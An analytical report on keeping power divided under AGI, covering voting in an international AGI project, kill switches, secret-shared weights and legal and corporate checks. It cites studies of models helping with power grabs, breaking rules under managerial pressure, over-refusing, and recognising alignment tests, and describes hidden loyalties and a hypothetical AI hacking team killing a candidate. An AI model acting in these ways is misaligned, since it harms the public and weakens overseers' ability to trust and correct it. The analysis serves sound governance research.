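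Members would stop training the most powerful models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Other countries that agreed not to train such models would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the equity, cheap access to some of the AI, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

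The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on how the AI should behave, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough chips could use to run it), and amending the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that allies need real influence over only a few decisions. America would run the project day to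 day, which would make America more likely to join and the project less likely to get stuck.

### Who could pass and block decisions

The shares of the vote depend on who buys the 23% and on whether countries in good standing can vote.

| Share of votes (%) | All equity votes | Companies own the 23% | Companies own the 23% and countries in good standing can't vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
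| Eight other founders | 15 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Other buyers | 23 | 0 | 0 |

If all the equity votes, America can pass any ordinary decision alone, and the rest of the world, with 48% of the vote, can't pass one that America opposes. For a major decision, America needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The eight other founders have 15, so the nine founders together can narrowly pass one even if every other country objects. Any four founders can block a major decision, however few votes they have, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it.

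If companies buy the 23%, however, America has 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. It also has this majority before the project has sold any of these shares. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing might not vote. In that case, America would reach two thirds as soon as companies owned 12 of the 23 points.

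The founders' rule would then be the only limit on America in major decisions. America would still need the support of five of the other eight founders. Even if the other four Five Eyes countries all agreed, it would have to persuade at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

But the draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's plan omits the founders' rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that draft, once companies held the 23%, America could decide by itself what limits to put on the AI, which countries were in good standing and how to amend the treaty. This is probably an oversight in a document that its author describes as unfinished. Negotiators could fix it by restoring the rule and capping each country's votes, as Intelsat did.

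A bigger problem is that the allies can block a major decision but can't correct one without America's agreement. Suppose six founders approve a limit on the AI's behaviour and later see it was a mistake. Changing it would take another major decision, which America could block indefinitely with its 52%. Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, the other governors could overrule the largest shareholder if nearly all of them agreed, but the AGI plan has no equivalent. Forethought also doesn't list the pace of development among the major decisions, so the allies apparently couldn't vote for a pause.

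### Why a coalition might resist a dictator

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition to be safer than one democracy. First, each country would fear losing power to the others, so it would insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than a single leader picked at random.

Suppose each of the nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of being a would-be dictator (an invented figure). A country acting alone runs that 10% risk, while the chance that at least five of the nine are would-be dictators is only about 0.09%.

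That calculation assumes equal votes, but under the plan the American president's representative decides all ordinary matters, so the risk for those is still 10%. The chances also aren't independent, because the same war or economic crisis could bring authoritarian leaders to power in several countries. The argument works much better for major decisions, where a would-be dictator in Washington would need the agreement of five other governments. They would have reason to refuse, if only to protect their own power. But most of them rely on the United States for defence, and Washington could put a lot of pressure on any one of them.

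The coalition would represent only about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity, though MacAskill and Hadshar's argument about orders of magnitude implies that this captures most of the benefit. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive roughly 1% of the equity as a country in good standing. Forethought admits that the plan is unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say.

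The US government might accept even these limits in exchange for the money, researchers and secure chip supply that allies could offer. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build a rival system, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Such threats would be more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, but Forethought thinks American leaders probably won't expect one.

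### Would America obey once it had superintelligence?

In a related note, Forethought argues against letting a private company build AGI first, partly because its chief executive might then ignore the board. An American president could likewise ignore the project's board of governors. The 2025 paper on Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive lead.

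The United States has a mixed record of keeping its agreements. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt promised Churchill in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war unless both agreed to stop. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in 1980, about a century later, and the Sioux have refused the compensation because they want the land back. American law also lets Congress override a treaty by passing a later statute, which leaves the other countries with no remedy in American courts.

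Forethought's plan therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. In one design that Bostrom describes, each country has a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. If the nine founders held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six founders could shut them down by not sending theirs.

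It is hard to choose how many of the founding countries should have to agree before the project is shut down. If any one founder could stop it, a hacker or a hostile government could force a shutdown by compromising a single country. With nine founders and a 2% chance of this per country each year, the project would face a 17% chance of a wrongful shutdown every year. If a shutdown required six founders, America could block it with the support of only three others.

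The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, using a technique called secret sharing, so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. In the simplest version of the technique, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder knows one other point on the line. Two founders can draw the line and read off the key, but one can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A more complicated curve raises the number of founders needed to six.

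Six of America's eight partners could therefore recover the model without American consent and run it on computers outside the United States. This ability would protect the partners better than their votes do, but it might also lead the US government to reject the plan.

But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an unencrypted copy exists during training, so the safeguard protects stored copies much better than copies in use. Chips that decrypt the weights only internally would help, but the American government would have physical access to half of the project's chips and could look for a way around the protection.

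Both safeguards are strongest before superintelligence exists. Today, disabling a kill switch might take engineers months, and allied inspectors could notice. With a superintelligent system's help, it might take hours, or officials could move a copy of the model to computers without a switch. The allies might well wait too long, because they would have to act on early suspicions against a country that protects most of them, and shut down their own most valuable project to do so.

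The founders' control over how the AI behaves could last longer. Forethought suggests, for example, that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. If developers could reliably train it to respect that limit, a president who wanted to defy the board would first have to retrain or replace the AI. The allies would need to agree on such limits, and check that the training had worked, while they could still stop the project.

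### Terms that expire

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreements. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will be better at designing a government for a world with AGI once they have had more time to think and have AI to help them. It also wants to fix each country's votes in the meantime, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens.

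Time limits are a good idea, but this five-year limit may expire when America has little reason to share control. In 1964 America traded later influence for early control because it expected its lead to fade. With AGI its lead might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that America might then be less willing to make that trade. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, five years would bring half a century of progress, after which America might no longer need Dutch chip-making machines or Japanese materials.

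The draft also has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continued, America would keep its 52%. If they lapsed, it would keep half the chips and probably the company that built the AI. Waiting would do it little harm in either case. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived and the five years had begun. Forethought doesn't list appointing that committee as a major decision, so America could perhaps choose its members. A safer treaty would reduce America's votes automatically on fixed dates unless the other founders agreed to a delay.

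### Forethought's doubts

Forethought only tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives and doesn't intend to develop it further. An international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one. It might fall behind its competitors or lose control of the AI through mismanagement. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more countries involved.

The project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The plan's goal is a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, so that the project can slow down at dangerous points without a rival overtaking it. As with Aschenbrenner's single national project, no independent rival would be left to check it. The author has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial pressure might lead companies to make AI safe anyway.

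### Letting the whole world buy shares

Bostrom proposes a rival arrangement, "Open Global Investment". One or more private companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The American government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this, so it would be much quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. It is mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

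His main argument is that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay fair compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. Investors in many countries, including rich and powerful Americans, would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project too. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide. He estimates that share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but less so than the American project.

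Shareholders can own most of a company without controlling it, however. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If just 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes. He offers these figures only as an illustration and would prefer to spread the votes widely. Even then, shareholder voting would be a poor substitute for an election by Popper's test, because people with no savings would have no votes.

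One commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because of concern about the risks of AI, and objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, but there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules.

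The American government can also control a company without taking anyone's shares. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic from defence contracts and used export controls to make the company withdraw two models. The Fifth Amendment would probably have given a foreign shareholder little protection in either case. Under Forethought's plan, by contrast, decisions about deploying a model would need the agreement of six founders.

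Open Global Investment therefore looks better than an international project if several companies stay close in AI development, because they can check one another and no government has to run a monopoly. If one company pulls far ahead, its foreign shareholders would have less power over it than allied founders would have over an international project, where they would at least have kill switches and half the computers.

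## Rules for AI systems, companies and governments that would keep power divided

If the United States builds AGI without partners, no foreign government will hold a key to its data centres. Checks on power would have to come from inside the country, through how developers train AI, how AI companies run themselves and legal limits on officials.

### An AI system that refuses to help

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic tries to train into its general-access Claude models. Seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. The document therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure would need, and to refuse to help, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

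One of the document's seven absolute prohibitions forbids Claude to help any group seize illegitimate and near-total control of a society, its armed forces or its economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge how someone is gaining power, whether elections, courts and the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. If a president who has just lost an election asks for a plan to postpone the handover, Claude should refuse. A president who wants help moving independent agencies under the White House is a harder case, because people in ordinary politics often seek power by lawful means. A leader who took over a democracy gradually would mostly make requests like the second.

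Askell and colleagues generally want Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than, for example, alert the authorities, partly because someone could trick it with false evidence. Someone plotting to seize power may therefore respond to a refusal by switching to another company's model. Anthropic also makes some specialised models that Claude's constitution doesn't fully cover. These could include a version built for the armed forces, where a refusal would matter most.

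Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce Claude's constitution. The Integrity Institute, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, calls it a tool for training a model rather than a source of legal liability. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't explain who may change the text or who must approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make changes difficult. That is reasonable for a new kind of document, but it means the ban on power grabs has no special protection.

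### An AI system that obeys the law

A private company is also an odd body to decide what counts as legitimate power, and Lawfare has asked where Anthropic gets the authority to write a "constitution". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that public law instead require AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble, like the "bad man" in an essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who cares only about the penalties.

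Their main example is set in 2032. President Palmer is struggling in her re-election campaign against Senator Stephens and would do better against his running mate. She secretly orders a team of AI hacking agents to kill Stephens, using an AI adviser that can pass orders down the military chain of command. The agents study his travel plans, take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan. They copy the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

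Human officers given that order would know it was murder and that they could go to prison for it. Their fear of prison has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Some of the dissenting justices thought this could cover an order like Palmer's. AI agents don't fear prison, and these agents are good at not getting caught. If they followed the law, the adviser would refuse to pass on the order, and the hackers would refuse to carry it out if it reached them some other way.

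The same problem could affect ordinary people's dealings with the state. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who loses their eyesight because a warden forged a doctor's note to withhold their medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law applies only to a "person". O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI from such jobs unless its developers could show that it rigorously followed the law. They doubt that governments should avoid AI agents altogether, since officials may need AI to supervise other AI and to keep up with foreign rivals.

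Law-following AI would have stopped Palmer, but it would not stop officials whose lawyers had found a legal justification for their conduct. It would probably have helped the NSA collect phone records after 2006, because the FISA court had approved the programme. It would also have enforced the voting rules that excluded Black citizens in Louisiana in 1904. Askell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking Claude to support checks on power even where the law doesn't require them, but then the outcome depends on Anthropic's view of those checks. For AI in the army and police, the law seems the better starting point, because voters can change it. A few absolute prohibitions could guard against a would-be dictator who changes the law first.

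### Whether models keep such rules

Current models do not reliably refuse to help users take power from others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 576 requests for help with gaining power, taking it from someone, or both. When the user wanted to take power from someone, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. They refused 13.8% of these requests when the target was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

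Many of the requests involve ordinary rivalry, such as competing for a promotion, so a low refusal rate isn't always bad. But the models gave at least some help in nearly 59% of the cases where a society would lose power. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and sent only one message each time, so the results may differ in normal use. Average refusal rates across all the power-related requests ranged from about 1% to 35% depending on the model, and a plotter could choose the most willing one. The 12 Chinese models refused somewhat more often than the 12 American ones, though the difference could be chance. So the results give no sign that AI from a democracy is better at protecting people from power grabs.

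Models break minor laws more readily. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time. Most tests of AI agents wouldn't detect this, because they measure whether the agent finished its task, as *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) points out. But a model that ignores a website's terms might still refuse to help with a murder, so the result is weak evidence about whether models would help with a coup.

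Pressure from superiors is more relevant. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a business. Financial incentives and demands from managers each led to many violations, even when the models' instructions stated the rule. Specifying the penalty could make violations more likely, because the models then weighed the penalty against the benefit, as Holmes's bad man would, instead of treating the rule as a duty.

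Models can also be too obedient. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models gave useful advice only 24.6% of the time when people wanted to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The figure was 32.9% when the body imposing the rule had no right to impose it. Simply training models to refuse more often might therefore help a usurper, because the models would refuse to help the usurper's opponents.

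Good test results may also mean less as models learn to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. At that rate, the model would suspect a test in all but about 40 of 1,000 cases. If it had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each case where it didn't suspect a test, there would be a 67% chance that it would not misbehave in any of those 40.

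A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and if it were equally suspicious in real use, it might behave well there too. But a certificate based on tests that the model suspects would be weak evidence. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that certification can't guarantee compliance and proposes legal tests that others can repeat.

### Checks inside AI companies

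In its paper on coups, Forethought recommends that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties inserted by the people who train them. The auditors would need access to the model, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code, because inserting a loyalty may require unusual steps that leave traces in these materials. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. After training, the company would store a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty inserted earlier.

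An executive who wanted AI help with a coup might need only a version of the model without its usual limits, even if the model had no hidden loyalty. Forethought suggests that companies avoid making such versions or require several people to approve access to them. It also suggests that companies log how staff use AI and review the logs later. A single request for the names of officers who admire the president could come from a historian, but dozens of related requests from the chief executive's office would be more suspicious. Routine research is the hardest risk to control, because engineers constantly retrain models for experiments and any of those runs could produce a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

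These measures block secret misuse by a few people, but the security staff who enforce them work for the executives they are supposed to watch. The measures are much stronger if outside auditors take part or a government contract requires them. Amodei suggests that AI companies also commit publicly, for example, not to stockpile military hardware and not to let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

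Anthropic also has a check on its leaders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune described its structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the founders will keep that vote unless fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

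The trust could try, through the board, to remove a chief executive who misused the company's AI. It can also object in public, because it provides the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). But the trustees would first have to discover the misuse. Although the trust's power has no end date, the company's rules allow that power to be amended, so the trust's security depends on the amendment procedure.

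A formal right to dismiss someone may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't function without them. If AI did most of the work, the outcome of such a dispute could depend on whether the company's AI systems obeyed the board or the person it had dismissed.

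### Legal limits on the government

Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He regards mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He thinks the US Constitution probably allows the government to record everything people say in public. Until now, so many recordings would have been hard to go through, but AI could do it. If 340 million Americans each speak 16,000 words a day, the total is about 5.4 trillion words a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million words, processing them all with AI would cost about $200 million a year. Amodei supports new legislation against such surveillance, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

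He is less absolute about autonomous weapons because democracies may need them to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Congress could, for example, require a judge's approval before armed robots operate inside the country, and require developers to build robots that check for that approval. Forethought adds that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers so that a loyalty hidden in one system can't spread to all of them.

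Federal law contains only fragments of such rules. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, no statute dealt specifically with AI surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it. In December 2024 Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It has made no similar declaration about robots that could police a city. Annual spending laws forbid agencies to pay for unauthorised propaganda. In 2005 Congress's auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by secretly paying a commentator, but they had no power to punish the violation.

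Any ban on surveillance would also need someone able to detect violations, and the courts were bad at detecting them in the NSA's secret programmes. Overseers in Congress and the courts would therefore need direct access to the logs of government AI, instead of relying on what the agencies chose to show them.

States have done more than Congress to regulate AI companies. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies it covers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting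 in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws could reveal a dangerous incident within days, whereas secret surveillance took years to become public. But they were written mainly for accidents and attacks. California defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, so an engineer who reported a hidden loyalty might not clearly qualify for protection. State laws would also have little force against a project run by the federal government, the arrangement Aschenbrenner predicts.

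### Who could remove the safeguards

Whoever trains an AI system can retrain it, and whoever writes a rule can usually rewrite it.

| Safeguard | Who could undo it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a model | The developer, by retraining it | Engineers who object, and outside tests of the new version |
| A legal duty to build law-following AI | Congress, or officials who reinterpret the law | A public vote, and courts |
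| Logs, audits and shared approval | The company's executives | Outside auditors, and terms in government contracts |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Those with the power to amend it | The amendment procedure, and publicity |
| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Congress, or an administration that breaks them secretly | Courts and legislators with access to the logs |
| Several suppliers | A government that merges the projects | Competitors that sue, and legislators who refuse the money |

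Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) shows why this is hard to solve inside the model. Claude must not undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it, so Anthropic could train it to stop refusing. Claude need not obey people who steal the model or bypass Anthropic's official procedures. But if those procedures approved the retraining, Claude could decline to help and still could not resist it. This restriction is reasonable because training might have given Claude bad values that people need to fix.

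Protection against Anthropic depends on Anthropic's procedures, which depend partly on the law. The law depends on officials to carry it out, and AI may replace many of them. These safeguards can support one another only while enough people in the companies and the government can still refuse.

Safeguards have to be in place before a lead becomes decisive. Today, a chief executive who wanted to remove a model's limits would need engineers to do it and would risk losing customers to a competitor. A president who wanted to merge the leading companies would face lawsuits from their owners. Once a lead was decisive, no rival could penalize the leader, and a leader who no longer needed staff could ignore their objections too.

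Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people accept the case for them. Leaders might also consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. Forethought thinks leaders have a selfish reason to agree on limits early, because they don't know who will hold power later. Republicans might accept restrictions on a president's AI because a Democrat could take office in January 2029, and Democrats could reason the same way. This uncertainty is probably the most promising basis for a law, but it will weaken if either side becomes confident of staying in power.

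### The cost of spreading power

Audits, approvals and separate teams take time. If they slowed American AI development by 10% for two years, the country would lose about 2.4 months of its lead. That loss would be tolerable with the 12-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible, but it would be 40% of a six-month lead. A developer could reduce the delay by automating some of the checks, provided that the AI doing the checking came from somebody else.

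Sharing AI capabilities so that nobody has exclusive access is riskier, because terrorists and foreign governments might get them too. Forethought proposes different access rules for each capability. Most people could have AI that gives strategic advice, which would let opposition parties match a president's advisers. AI that finds security flaws would go first to those who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people would have access to it.

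Michael Dickens goes further in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*. He distinguishes giving many people their own AI from letting a majority vote on what one superintelligence does, since a majority vote could still leave minorities unprotected. His plan begins by giving everyone a capable assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers then make an improvement too small for the new generation to defeat all the existing systems combined, give that to everyone, and repeat the process. A developer that kept a new version for itself couldn't use it to overpower everyone else.

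A developer that owns more of the world's computing power needs a smaller lead in model quality to overpower everyone else. Suppose an AI force's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its models, and everyone else unites against the developer. With 20% of the world's computing power, the developer would need models more than four times as good as everyone else's to win. With 40%, models just over one and a half times as good would be enough, and with half, any lead would be enough. Giving everyone the same model would therefore not keep power divided unless computing power were divided too.

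Dickens gives his plan only a 1 to 10% chance of working and would rather pause AI development. The plan would need much the same enforcement as a pause, including an international agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down data centres remotely. If attacking is easier than defending, giving everyone powerful AI could be disastrous. A commenter on his essay suggested identifying the most destructive capabilities in advance and delaying them until defences were ready. This would help but would slow the process further. A country couldn't follow the plan while seeking a decisive lead, because the plan works only if nobody ever has one.
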